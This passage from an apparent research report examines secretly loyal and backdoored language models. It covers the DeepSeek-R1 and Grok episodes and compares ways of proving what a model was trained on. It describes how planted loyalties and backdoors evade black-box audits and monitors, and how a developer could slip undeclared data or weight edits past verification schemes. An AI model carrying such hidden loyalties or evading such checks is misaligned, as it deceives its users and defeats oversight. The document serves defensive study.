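| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 15–95% | 22.5 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 1–91% | 15.5 |

These counts are too small to show how accurate the monitor is. The ranges overlap almost completely, and one more poisoned conversation among the three in the last row would have doubled that row's proportion. The number of poisoned conversations available to find also fell across the samples, so the apparent fall from 71% to 33% doesn't mean that the monitor got worse. It gave the top rating to two harmless conversations in each sample, and the likelihood ratio (the odds that a top-rated conversation is poisoned, divided by the same odds for the whole data set) stayed at roughly 20.

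If the ratio stayed at 20 when only one conversation in a thousand was poisoned, about one top-rated conversation in 50 would be poisoned. A reviewer could cope with that, since a single example of a model helping to plan political violence should be enough to start an investigation. In the 3.125% sample, the two false alarms were sexually or otherwise explicit conversations, which a reviewer could easily tell apart from the poisoned one. However, nobody has tested the monitor with only one poisoned conversation in a thousand, and the poisoned conversations in this experiment were blatant.

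A more skilled attacker might use data that looks harmless. *How Secret Loyalty Differs* describes experiments by Draganov and colleagues in which a fondness for the United Kingdom passed from one model to another through training data, even after the researchers had removed every explicit reference to the country. Screening the data with a judge that knew exactly how the attack worked did not prevent this. Questioning the finished model worked somewhat better than screening the data, the reverse of what Lamerton and Roger found. But fondness for a country is very different from a plan to secretly serve its government, and nobody has shown that data of this kind could teach a model such a plan.

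*How Secret Loyalty Differs* argues that planting a loyalty should take more poisoned examples than planting a simple backdoor, which would give filters more chances to catch one. A reader replied that a large model would need little teaching because it already knows who the powerful actors are and what they want. Lamerton and Roger's results favour the essay so far. Their fixed-trigger backdoor was fully reliable after fewer than 1,000 examples, while the loyalty was less reliable even after tens of thousands. But they tested small models, so the results may not hold for the large ones the reader described.

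### White-box tests since May 2026

Lamerton and Roger used only black-box techniques on the models themselves and invited others to try white-box techniques. No white-box audit of the models from their paper seems to have appeared by December 2026. The closest work came out of a July hackathon on secret loyalties.

For that event, 2vane's *LoyalLens* trained new loyal models, with fictional principals, from the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each had a control whose training data differed only by about 120 tokens in the answers. A probe on the models' activations distinguished the loyal models from their controls perfectly (AUROC 1.00), even on prompts that did not mention the principal.

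2vane compares this with the 0% that black-box audits achieved at the first three levels, but the two figures measure different things. Because the loyal model and its control are so similar, the probe must be responding to the effects of the planted loyalty. An auditor with a suspicious download would not have such a control, and any other clean model would differ from the suspect in many harmless ways. The probe also failed to transfer from one principal to another, so an auditor would need a new probe for each principal. In *Secret-loyalty model organisms*, xero91 has since published ten small models, with principals in five categories, to test whether one probe can work across them.

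2vane also tested whether the models favoured their principal more strongly when the principal had more at stake. They did not, which suggests that training had produced a liking for the principal rather than a goal of advancing the principal's interests. Someone who planted a loyalty hoping that a model would replicate itself at the right moment would need the model to have that goal.

Results on other kinds of deception are mixed. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports probes that were highly effective at catching models lying about a hidden goal, in a setting where earlier probes had failed. According to the paper, the main difference is that its probes were trained on a much more varied set of falsehoods. Such a probe might miss a secretly loyal model that never has to lie because nobody asks it the right question.

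### A serious but tractable threat

Kwon and colleagues argue that researchers should treat secret loyalties as a separate problem. They consider the threat serious because people can already train freely downloadable models to have loyalties that black-box audits miss, and because rules and public scrutiny can restrain only the loyalties that people know about. They consider the problem tractable because a secret loyalty always has a particular principal. An auditor can therefore list the actors who might want a model to serve them, which is not possible for all the goals that a model might acquire by accident.

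*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (Banerjee, 2026) estimates the length of that list. It gives about 25 high-priority names, mostly senior officials and the heads of AI companies, or between 500 and 2,000 names if every insider with access to training is included. With the 100 conditions and 20 conversations used above, the shorter list would take 50,000 conversations and the longer one 1 to 4 million.

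Another of Banerjee's reasons for optimism is that different companies' models are unlikely to share a loyalty, so a user could give several models the same task and look for disagreements. This works better against an insider at one company than against poisoned web text, which several developers might collect. Banerjee also expects that exposing a loyalty would let the authorities stop whoever planted it from trying again. But they would have to find the right person, and the principal's name is only a lead. An admirer could plant a loyalty to a politician without the politician's knowledge, and so could an enemy who hoped somebody would find it.

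Kwon and colleagues also set out a research agenda, summarised in Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*. Researchers would build test models that cover both dimensions, measure existing defences against them, and study which ways of planting a loyalty are practical. They would also look for ways to find and remove a loyalty after training, and check whether backdoors survive the training used to build safety classifiers, the models that screen other models' inputs and outputs. Some of this work has begun, including the hackathon's detection challenge, which used models such as *sl-organism-c-7b*. Only participants and safety researchers can access that model, and they have to work out whether it has a loyalty.

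The strongest objection to the claim that detection is tractable is that a short list of possible principals helps only if the auditor has a good test for each one. Lamerton and Roger's auditor had the right name at level 4, and 95% of the answers still revealed nothing. Their models were also small, with a narrow loyalty and no known ability to recognise a test. A larger model that chose when to act on its loyalty could hide it better, and a shorter list of principals would not help an auditor predict when it would act.

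Banerjee's best answer is that a developer could plant a loyalty to each of the 25 names in a separate copy of a clean model, learn how each loyalty appears in the model's internals, and search the suspect model for the same signs. Training 25 copies would be affordable, but nobody has yet shown that a probe built on an auditor's own loyal models can recognise a loyalty that somebody else planted by another method.

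## DeepSeek-R1 and Grok: inferring intent from a released model

Lamerton and Roger knew that their models were loyal because they had made them so. People who notice something odd in a commercial model have to judge from its behaviour whether somebody intended it. Outsiders faced this problem in 2025 with DeepSeek-R1, and twice with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, though none of these episodes involved self-replication.

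### Less secure code for Tibet

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that R1 writes less secure code when its instructions mention subjects sensitive to the Chinese government. CrowdStrike sells security software and ends the article by offering a free trial, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results.

The researchers ran the published weights themselves, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the answers. They wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 versions of the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before the user's message. The basic version described R1 as an assistant that generates code. Others added a phrase such as "for a financial institution", "based in Tibet", or both. The researchers sent each of the 6,050 resulting prompts five times, for a total of 30,250 requests.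 Another language model rated how vulnerable the code in each answer was. It identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on 85 answers that a person had also rated.

The added phrases had nothing to do with the tasks, so they should have made no difference. As controls, the researchers used the basic prompt and phrases about American companies or ordinary institutions such as healthcare providers. With the basic prompt, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. When the researchers added that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%.

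CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but the comparison changes both the kind of system and the place. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes earlier figures that the company gave to the *Washington Post*, including a rate for industrial control systems with no mention of Tibet.

| What the prompt said the code was for | Answers with vulnerable code |
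|---|---|
| Nothing specified | 19% |
| An industrial control system | 22.8% |
| An industrial control system based in Tibet | 27.2% |
| An industrial control system run by the Islamic State | 42.1% |

If all four figures come from the same experiment, Tibet accounts for only 4.4 of the 8.2 percentage points. Each version of the prompt produced 250 answers, so 4.4 points is a difference of 11 answers. If the answers are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +12 points, so chance alone could explain it.

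CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. These results presumably combine many versions of the prompt, which would make them more reliable, but the company did not publish the rates. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects CrowdStrike of picking its worst examples. If 120 versions were each compared with the basic prompt, about six would pass the usual 5% significance test even if no phrase had any effect.

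The evidence on refusals is much clearer. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always wrote it. In some of these cases, R1 planned a full answer in its reasoning and then declined to give it. CrowdStrike ran the model without any outside filter, so the refusals must come from the weights.

### An unsuccessful replication

*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code* describes four tests of the result that gersonkroiz ran with Aditya Singh. They followed CrowdStrike's approach with two of its trigger phrases and a control, using 20 tasks and five answers to each. They then replaced the five-point rating with yes-or-no questions about particular flaws, and tried 282 samples from a standard security test that finds flaws with a program rather than a language model. None of these showed a noticeable difference.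 R1's general coding ability didn't seem to suffer either.

The failure is only limited evidence against CrowdStrike's finding. If the true rates of vulnerable answers were 19% without a trigger and 27.2% with one, a test with 100 answers per phrase would find a significant difference only about 28% of the time, and a test with 282 would find one about 64% of the time. In the first test, the grader also rated about 85% of R1's answers as vulnerable even without a trigger, which left little room for an increase. The experimenters say they have no security background and that CrowdStrike left out many details of its design.

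Another possible explanation is that any irrelevant detail distracts a model from writing good code. *SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) tested six models, including R1, with prompts that mentioned industries such as healthcare and nuclear power. Automatic checks flagged 11.4% of the resulting programs, compared with 14.0% for neutral prompts, but the difference could be due to chance. This makes general distraction less likely, although R1 returned code for only 43% of the prompts, and no prompt mentioned a politically sensitive group.

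So R1's refusals are well established, and its less secure code is a plausible finding that still needs an independent replication.

### What could have caused R1's behaviour

Some readers inferred intent from the finding. The think tank FDD (2025) wrote that the study highlighted threats of "adversarial influence and cyber espionage" from Chinese models. According to Uren, the Republican congressman Darin LaHood said it showed that the Chinese Communist Party would use any tool to undermine American security. But CrowdStrike itself said it lacked the information to determine the cause, and thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained its models specifically to write insecure code.

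The best explanation for the refusals is that the developer chose them. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", as CrowdStrike points out. R1's behaviour fits those rules closely. For *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) wrote 30 questions on each of 96 sensitive topics. R1 censored every question on 66 of the topics, usually by giving a stock answer that praised China or repeated its official position.

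The case that DeepSeek also decided to sabotage code is much weaker. The worst rate in the table is for the Islamic State, which Western models also decline to help. A campaign against the Chinese government's domestic critics would presumably not target the Islamic State most heavily. The figures seem to fit better with a model that writes worse code for any group its training data describe as bad. Sabotage is still possible, because a careful saboteur would keep the flaws rare, as in the hypothetical coding model that Banerjee and Aarne describe.

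An insider acting alone could have produced exactly the same outputs as a company decision, so no amount of prompting would separate the two.

An outsider might have planted flawed code in public repositories that mention Tibet or Falun Gong. Experts who spoke to the *Post* raised the possibility of tampering, and also the possibility that code from such places is of lower quality. In either case, other companies' models should show a similar effect if they trained on the same repositories. CrowdStrike tested Western models on the same prompts, but it published only their baseline rates and their willingness to help Falun Gong. How often those models wrote flawed code when the prompt mentioned these topics would be among the most useful evidence in the case.

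CrowdStrike prefers the explanation that the effect is an unintended result of training. It suggests that political training taught R1 to associate certain names with something negative, and that this association affected the code it wrote. Naseh and colleagues found a related effect when they fine-tuned a small model on reasoning examples that included a few censored answers about Taiwan. The model also began to skip its reasoning on some science questions. If R1 reasoned less carefully about code for sensitive groups, it would probably make more mistakes, but nobody seems to have tested this.

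This explanation does not fit well with results from a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama on R1's answers. CrowdStrike says that this model often showed even more extreme biases in its code than R1 did. Yet Naseh and colleagues found that it censored only 0.15% of about 10,000 prompts that R1 had censored. The code effect apparently does not depend on the censorship. Llama might have picked up the effect from R1's answers without the censorship, or might have had it already. Anyone could check the second possibility by running the same coding prompts on the original Llama.

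DeepSeek could narrow the question down much further by running CrowdStrike's prompts on the checkpoint from the end of each stage of R1's training. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes these stages and names the checkpoints. The first checkpoint to show the effect would suggest which records to examine.

| Checkpoint | What this stage added | Records to examine if the effect first appears here |
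|---|---|---|
| V3-Base | Pretraining, mostly on web pages and e-books | Public code and text about the groups concerned |
| Dev1 | Thousands of example conversations with reasoning | The examples and their sources |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning, mainly on reasoning tasks | The scoring rules |
| Dev3 | Fine-tuning on a wider mixture, including software engineering | The coding examples and who chose them |
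| R1 | Reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and safe answers | The safety guidelines and the answers labelled under them |

A behaviour can first appear at a later training stage than the one that introduced it, as the poisoning experiments by Hu and colleagues showed. DeepSeek would therefore also have to repeat the suspect stage from a clean checkpoint.

DeepSeek's safety guidelines could be particularly informative. The company trained its safety reward model on answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labelled safe or unsafe under these guidelines. A rule against giving certain groups secure code would be close to proof that the company chose this behaviour. If the guidelines dealt only with political statements, the behaviour would be more likely to be unintended. A batch of labels that contradicted the guidelines and came from one account would point to an insider.

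### The instruction in Grok's prompt

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked about other things. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that asked for a player's statistics.

xAI explained the next day that somebody had made "an unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt on X at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. In the statement, which Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout White Genocide* quotes, the company said that the change had told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) adds that the change had circumvented xAI's review process.

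The timing makes it very unlikely that the behaviour was an unintended result of training. It started suddenly, affected unrelated questions and stopped within hours, and xAI says it found and reversed a written instruction for Grok to behave this way. The effects of poisoned training data would not normally appear and disappear this quickly either. An outsider could have broken into xAI's systems and edited the prompt, but the company promised new checks on its employees, which suggests that it blamed someone inside the company.

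It is much harder to distinguish an insider acting alone from a decision by the company or one of its leaders. xAI says nobody authorised the change, but it would have had good reason to say so in either case. SpaceDaily reports that Musk had accused South African leaders of "openly pushing for genocide of white people". This makes the topic less surprising but does not show who edited the prompt. An employee might have hoped to please Musk or to embarrass the company. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI gave a similar explanation for an incident in February. A second unapproved change in three months would suggest weak controls but would not identify who was responsible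 for either.

Grok told one user that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the subject. The answer was partly right, since the instruction did exist. But Grok could have produced that answer from the prompt alone, so it is not evidence that the company approved the change.

The prompt's edit history, including the account that made the change and any approval it received, is the record most likely to settle the matter. If the account belonged to a junior employee, investigators would also need messages and testimony to find out whether someone senior had asked for the edit.

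### Grok 4's searches for Musk's views

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and users soon noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this at the first attempt. Simon Willison, an independent researcher, asked which side Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and demanded a one-word answer. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject.

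*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* cites this episode as a warning, describing a deployed model that systematically consulted one person's views. The behavior resembles a secret loyalty, but xAI says it was not deliberate. According to a company statement that Willison quotes, Grok reasoned that it was an AI made by xAI and had no opinions, so it looked for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company.

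The available evidence favours this explanation. The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025) found no such instruction in the system prompt. Briefly's *New Grok AI model surprises experts by checking Elon Musk's views* reports that the prompt told Grok to look for sources representing all sides of controversial questions. Users could also watch the searches as they happened, and anyone planting a secret loyalty would probably have hidden them.

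None of this rules out a decision by the company. The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025) describes Musk's efforts to make Grok challenge what he sees as "woke" orthodoxy. If xAI had rewarded political answers that Musk would like, Grok might have learned to look up his posts to produce them. An insider with access to the training data could have produced the same behavior. An outsider could have published text that encouraged Grok to defer to Musk, but this hardly seems necessary when so many ordinary web pages already connect the two.

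Outsiders could test xAI's explanation by giving a rival company's model the same prompt and search tool and telling it that it was Grok, made by xAI. If that model also searched for Musk's posts, the inference that xAI describes would be enough to explain the behaviour. If it did not, Grok's own training would become a more likely cause. The examples and scoring rules that xAI used to train Grok on questions of opinion would be the deciding evidence. A rule that rewarded agreement with Musk would show that somebody wanted at least the agreement, even if nobody planned the searches.

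xAI changed the system prompt after both episodes, but the two changes provide different evidence. In May, the company removed an instruction and the behaviour stopped, which is good evidence that the instruction had caused it. In July, it added one, telling Grok not to base its preferences on its developers' public statements. A new instruction can suppress a habit wherever the habit came from, so its success says little about the cause. The July prompt also said that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", which suggests that xAI saw the prompt as only part of the problem.

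### Checking a prompt and checking weights

A system prompt is ordinary text, so investigators can read it, compare it with earlier versions and run the model with a suspicious line removed. They still have to test what each line does. In NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), which covers a later episode, in July, the data scientist Patrick Hall points out that language models do not precisely understand their system prompts. But the test is simple, and xAI announced the cause of the May episode in about a day.

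Anyone can download R1's weights, by contrast, but no one has determined from them why the model might write less secure code for some groups. The weights contain no readable statement of purpose, and removing any part responsible would require finding it first.

xAI began publishing Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub after the May episode, so outsiders can now read what the company says it is using. To confirm that its servers run the same text, they would need access to xAI's systems or some technical proof from the company.

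## Proving what a model was trained on

R1's weights are public, but studying them might not reveal a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test of a finished model can find certain kinds of backdoor. An investigator may therefore have to rely on the developer's account of the training, which could be false. Several groups have looked for ways for a developer to prove what it trained on.

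Despite the theorem, investigators can still make progress on some backdoors. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that someone plants only by pairing chosen training inputs with a harmful response. Anyone with as many labelled examples as the planter used can repeat the planter's training and recover the trigger, the condition that sets off the backdoor. According to Kaneko, the known backdoors with cryptographic protection are planted in other ways, such as through the random numbers used in training or direct changes to the weights. The result concerns reconstructing a trigger rather than noticing that a backdoor exists, and an investigator would still have to find the examples. But it suggests that a good proof of training should cover the data, which would contain the examples, as well as the random numbers and every change to the weights.

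### How Proof-of-Training-Data works

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines Proof-of-Training-Data as any method that lets a developer convince a verifier, such as a regulator, of which data produced a model. The method it proposes relies on cryptographic hashes. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file in such a way that nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same code. A published hash can therefore serve as a commitment, because the developer can reveal the file later but can't substitute another one.

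The method has five steps.

1. The developer fixes its data set and computes a seed from it. A seed is the number from which a program generates the random choices in training.
2. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. The developer trains the model and saves checkpoints at regular intervals.
3. The developer gives the verifier a transcript containing the data, the training code and settings, and the checkpoints.
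4. The verifier computes the seed again and checks that the starting weights and the data order follow from it.
5. The verifier tests each segment (the training between two checkpoints) for signs that the model had just seen the declared data. The verifier then reruns the segments that look suspicious, along with a few random ones.

The formula for the seed is

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(d_a) ∘ r)

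where H is the hash, d₁ to d_a are the training examples, ∘ joins codes end to end, and r is a 32-bit number that the developer chooses. If the developer changed one character of one document, the seed would change, and with it the starting weights and the whole data order. To pass off a false data set as the real one, the developer would need it to lead to the same final weights in an order that the developer cannot control. Choi and colleagues argue informally that this is infeasible for large networks, but they have not proved it.

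The seed also limits what a developer can hide in the random numbers, because the developer can try about 4.3 billion different values of r but can't choose the numbers directly. Goldwasser and colleagues say any proof of training would have to cover these random numbers.

### The memorisation test

Rerunning the whole of training would cost as much as the original run. Choi and colleagues found a cheaper check, which works because a model briefly predicts its latest training examples better than comparable new text. They measure this with the loss L, a number that is lower the better the model predicts a text:

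M(d, W) = average of L(d′, W) over held-out examples d′ − L(d, W)

Here d is a training example, W is a checkpoint, and the held-out examples are ones that the developer kept out of training. The verifier looks at how much M rises over a segment:

Δ(d, i) = M(d, W_i) − M(d, W_{i−1})

Suppose the average loss on held-out text is 3.0 at both checkpoints, while the loss on one document falls from 3.0 to 2.9. Then M rises from 0 to 0.1, which suggests that the model was trained on the document between the two checkpoints. One document is weak evidence, so the verifier samples documents from the segment and counts how many have a Δ above the median for the whole data set. If the declared order were false, about half would be above the median, and the probability of finding at least 65 out of 100 above it would be about 0.2%.

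Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, the model's memorisation of each segment of training data was strongest at the checkpoint immediately after it. They found the same pattern in the published checkpoints of three Pythia models, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, whose developers had released the exact data order. Testing 1% of the examples was usually enough. The effect was clearer in larger models, and in the smallest one it faded towards the end of training.

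They then imitated several ways in which a developer might cheat.

| Deception | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| Joining the start of one run to the end of another | An unusually large change in the weights, and no memory after the join of data from before it |
| Inventing checkpoints between two real ones | No memorisation of the data declared for those checkpoints |
| Leaving out some of the declared data | Too many declared examples that the model shows no sign of having seen |
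| Adding undeclared data | A rerun of the segment that ends at different weights |

The new tests take about 1.3% as much compute as the original training. For each segment, the verifier computes the loss on the equivalent of four samples, each containing 1% as many examples as the segment. Computing the loss on an example takes about a third as much compute as training on it, so the total is 4 × 0.01 × 1/3. Each rerun of a segment would add another 5.6% in the GPT-2 run, which had 18 segments.

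### How much undeclared data could go unnoticed

The memorisation test can't detect undeclared data, because the verifier doesn't know which examples to test. Only a rerun can do that. Even an honest rerun never ends at exactly the same weights, since processors introduce small numerical differences, so the verifier has to allow some error:

error = ‖Ŵ_i − W_i‖ / ½(‖Ŵ_i − W_{i−1}‖ + ‖W_i − W_{i−1}‖)

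where Ŵ_i is the result of the rerun and the bars measure the distance between two sets of weights. The verifier becomes suspicious if the error exceeds a chosen limit.

In the GPT-2 experiments, reruns detected an extra 5% of computer code in a single segment. In a small Pythia model, they detected an extra 1/32, or about 3%, of ordinary text. Choi and colleagues report no tests of smaller additions.

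A backdoor may need far less data than the extra 5%, which came to about 25 million tokens for a GPT-2 segment of about 490 million. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to plant their gibberish backdoor came to about 420,000 tokens, which is less than 0.1% of one such segment, or about 0.005% of each if spread over all 18. The 0.1% of pretraining data that Hu and colleagues poisoned to make agents issue a harmful command is also a much smaller share than any of these additions.

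The verifier also has to rerun the right segment. If all the undeclared data were in one of the 18 segments and the verifier reran two at random, the chance of including that segment would be 11%. A large addition would cause a noticeable jump in the weights, but a small one might not. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet find backdoors inserted through a small amount of data or a small direct change to the weights. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the developer cannot commit in advance to data that the model will generate during training.

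Proof-of-Training-Data is therefore better for checking large claims, such as whether a developer trained on a whole collection of hacking manuals. The verifier also needs the developer's confidential data and weights, and hardware that can approximately reproduce the training.

### Training Witnesses and a record of every step

In September 2026, Liu and Sharma published a more sensitive method in *Training Witnesses*. Their system, Witnesses, records every training step instead of relying on occasional checkpoints. It is meant to show which data the developer used and to rule out the use of certain other data.

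1. The developer commits to the code for a training step and to the starting weights. The system measures the size of the code, so that nobody can hide a large data set inside it.
2. At each step, a recording program stores hashes of the training examples and fingerprints of the model before and after the step. The fingerprints cover the weights and the optimiser's state, which is the information about earlier steps that training uses to decide the next change.
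3. The program signs each record and includes in it a hash of the previous one. Altering an old record would break the chain.
4. Once a step is on record, a number computed from the record determines whether the program reruns the step. The developer therefore cannot know beforehand which steps it will check.
5. The verifier checks the chain, the results of the reruns, and whether the released weights match the record.

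To check whether a developer trained on a particular passage, the verifier computes the passage's hash and looks for it in the record, which contains a hash for every sequence of a certain length in the training data. If the record is complete and the hash is missing, the developer did not train on that passage. Liu and Sharma offer protection against false claims that data was withheld, but only if the verifier has both the training data and the model.

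This kind of search finds only exact wording. It cannot show that no document encouraged the model to copy itself, since such a document could be worded in many ways. The search would be more useful after a scanner had recovered a planted sentence or command long enough to look up.

The chance of catching a dishonest developer depends on how many steps are false. Undeclared data would normally alter the optimiser's state, which the reruns compare in full. If the program reruns each step with probability p, then for k false steps

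P(all k escape) ≤ (1 − p)^k

Liu and Sharma used a p of 1%. A developer with one false step would then have up to a 99% chance of escaping detection. The maximum would fall to 37% with 100 false steps and 8% with 250. If someone scattered 250 undeclared documents through a long run, nearly all would land in different steps, so the system would probably catch at least one.

If the same documents were packed into ten steps, they could escape detection 90% of the time. All 250 would fit into a single step of the size Choi and colleagues used for GPT-2. Souly and colleagues scattered their documents, and concentrating them might not plant the backdoor as well. Still, Liu and Sharma spread the undeclared data evenly in their tests, which makes it easier for the system to detect. Rerunning 10% of the steps would reduce the chance that all ten false steps escape detection to 35%, but would take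 more computation.

The guarantee is also much weaker against someone who edits the weights directly and leaves the optimiser's state alone. The fingerprint doesn't capture everything about the weights, so an edit could in theory leave it unchanged. The rerun could then catch the edit only by comparing one randomly chosen weight. If the edit changed a thousandth of the weights, the chance of catching it would be only 1 in 100,000 per step. But a useful edit of this kind may be hard to design. When Liu and Sharma tried on a model with 100 million parameters, the fingerprint exposed all the attempts they report.

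The largest model tested had 2.02 billion parameters. Recording its training added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use. This overhead is low enough for routine use, although leading models are far larger and train on many more processors than the two used in this test.

The main weakness is that the recording program runs on the developer's own computers, so its security depends on the developer being unable to imitate or modify it. Liu and Sharma scrambled the program to make this difficult, but they call that difficulty an engineering assumption. They also asked an AI agent, Kimi K3, to produce a valid record of a training run that used undeclared data, and it failed after eight hours. This is some evidence that the program would stop a casual cheat, but very little that it would stop an intelligence service, which could spend months on the problem. Their design also allows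 a cryptographic proof instead of the scrambled program, but this would be slower.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. A developer could use one to prove that a committed data set and a declared procedure produced its model, without showing anybody the data or the weights. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) explains that the public part of the proof contains the procedure, so the developer could not hide it. This helps an investigator, who can then inspect the procedure.

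These proofs require much less trust than the other methods. A dishonest developer has a negligible chance of proving a false statement if the cryptography is secure and the proof describes the training correctly. The obstacle is the amount of computation required, because the prover has to translate every multiplication in training into a form that the verifier can check and account for all the intermediate numbers.

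*zkDL* (2023) dates the first such proof for deep learning to 2023. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later system, Kaizen, needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a modest image classifier. Proving has since become fast enough for some kinds of fine-tuning. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists a system called VeriLoRA that takes 122 to 249 seconds per step on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. It covers a form of fine-tuning that needs less computation because most of the weights stay fixed and only a small added set changes.

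At those rates, proving 1,000 fine-tuning steps would take between 34 and 69 hours on one processor, which a company could accept for an important model. But each proof takes about a thousand times as long as the step it proves. If the same ratio held for pretraining, a three-month run would take 250 years to prove on the same hardware. Liu and Sharma cite a 2026 proposal by Peigné and colleagues to use dedicated hardware to prove the training of the most advanced models, but describe it as a formal sketch.

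Some systems need less computation because they prove less. *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) links a model to a data set that an authority has signed, without proving each training step. This would be of limited use against planting, because a model that learned from the approved data set could also have been trained on a few hundred documents from elsewhere.

Liang and colleagues' method proves only how well a finished model does on a test. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses the test texts, and the developer proves the score. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations on a 512-token text took 131 seconds. The method prevents a developer from swapping in a better-behaved model for the audit. It does not reveal a backdoor if the auditor's texts don't contain the trigger, and it does not verify how the developer trained the model.

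### Secure hardware

Another approach is to use evidence from the computer chips that run the training. A trusted execution environment is a part of a chip that runs a program in isolation, so that even the operating system cannot read or secretly alter the program's memory. The chip can also produce an attestation, a signed measurement of the software it loaded. An outsider can check the signature against the manufacturer's key. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the chipmaker Nvidia has extended this protection to the processors used for AI and to the connections between them.

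*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how chips could document a training run. Each chip would use an internal key to sign a record of the software present at the start and of any data or code loaded later. An auditor with the complete logs could check them against the signatures.

Much existing hardware offers this protection only on general-purpose processors, which *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes as too slow for training large models. It proposes training on ordinary AI processors and having a protected processor recompute a random sample of the work. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a similar system for fine-tuning, in which the provider publishes hashes of the model's intermediate states and a protected processor can later recompute chosen parts of the training. Both save a lot of computation, but a random sample could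 miss a few false steps, as it could with Witnesses.

Anyone who relies on an attestation has to trust the chip's manufacturer and design. Namazi and colleagues point out that these environments are vulnerable to side-channel attacks, which deduce secrets from physical traces such as timing. An attacker who obtained a signing key this way could forge attestations. If the suspect is a government with influence over the manufacturer, the attestation may be worth little.

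### Trust, cost and scale

| Method | What the verifier must trust | Cost | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Training-Data | Statistical tests, and that no small additions escaped them | 1.3% of the training computation, plus reruns | 1 billion parameters |
| Witnesses | A scrambled program on the developer's computers | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | 2.02 billion parameters |
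| Zero-knowledge proof of every step | The cryptography and the translation of training into a proof | About 1,000 times the original step | 13 billion parameters, limited fine-tuning only |
| Secure hardware | The chip's manufacturer and design | Depends on the chips; impractical for large models on general-purpose processors | No full run of a leading model in the works above |

Based on figures available in December 2026, a zero-knowledge proof is realistic for a short fine-tuning run when the developer is a suspect. For pretraining, only the other methods are plausibly affordable. A developer could combine them, for example by running the recording program from Witnesses inside secure hardware. Anyone trying to cheat would then have to defeat both the chip and the program, though nobody seems to have tested this combination on a large run.

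### What a valid proof leaves open

A developer that wanted to plant a behaviour could include the poisoned documents in its declared data, train as it said it would, and still produce a valid proof. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about verified computing in general, where a certificate can show that a program ran on a given input but not that the input was sound.

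This is a serious objection to treating a proof as a certificate of safety, but less so to using it as evidence, because the developer can no longer remove the documents or deny having used them. Someone still has to find those documents, which is no easier with a proof than it is for a developer screening its own data.

The code raises a similar problem. Witnesses allows a developer to keep its training code secret and prove only that the same code ran throughout. The proof would still be valid if that code planted the behaviour, so people also need to read it. Goldwasser and colleagues add that verification is much harder when a provider supplies expertise as well as computing power. A verifier can check whether the provider followed a standard procedure, but may not know whether an unfamiliar one is harmless.

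In reinforcement learning, Witnesses could in principle record each scored attempt as a piece of training data. But the record would not show why an attempt scored highly unless the declared computation included the scoring rule. If the rule were left out, someone could reward a model for copying itself, and the proof would show only that the training had used the resulting scores correctly. Liu and Sharma tested their system on pretraining, where this problem does not arise.

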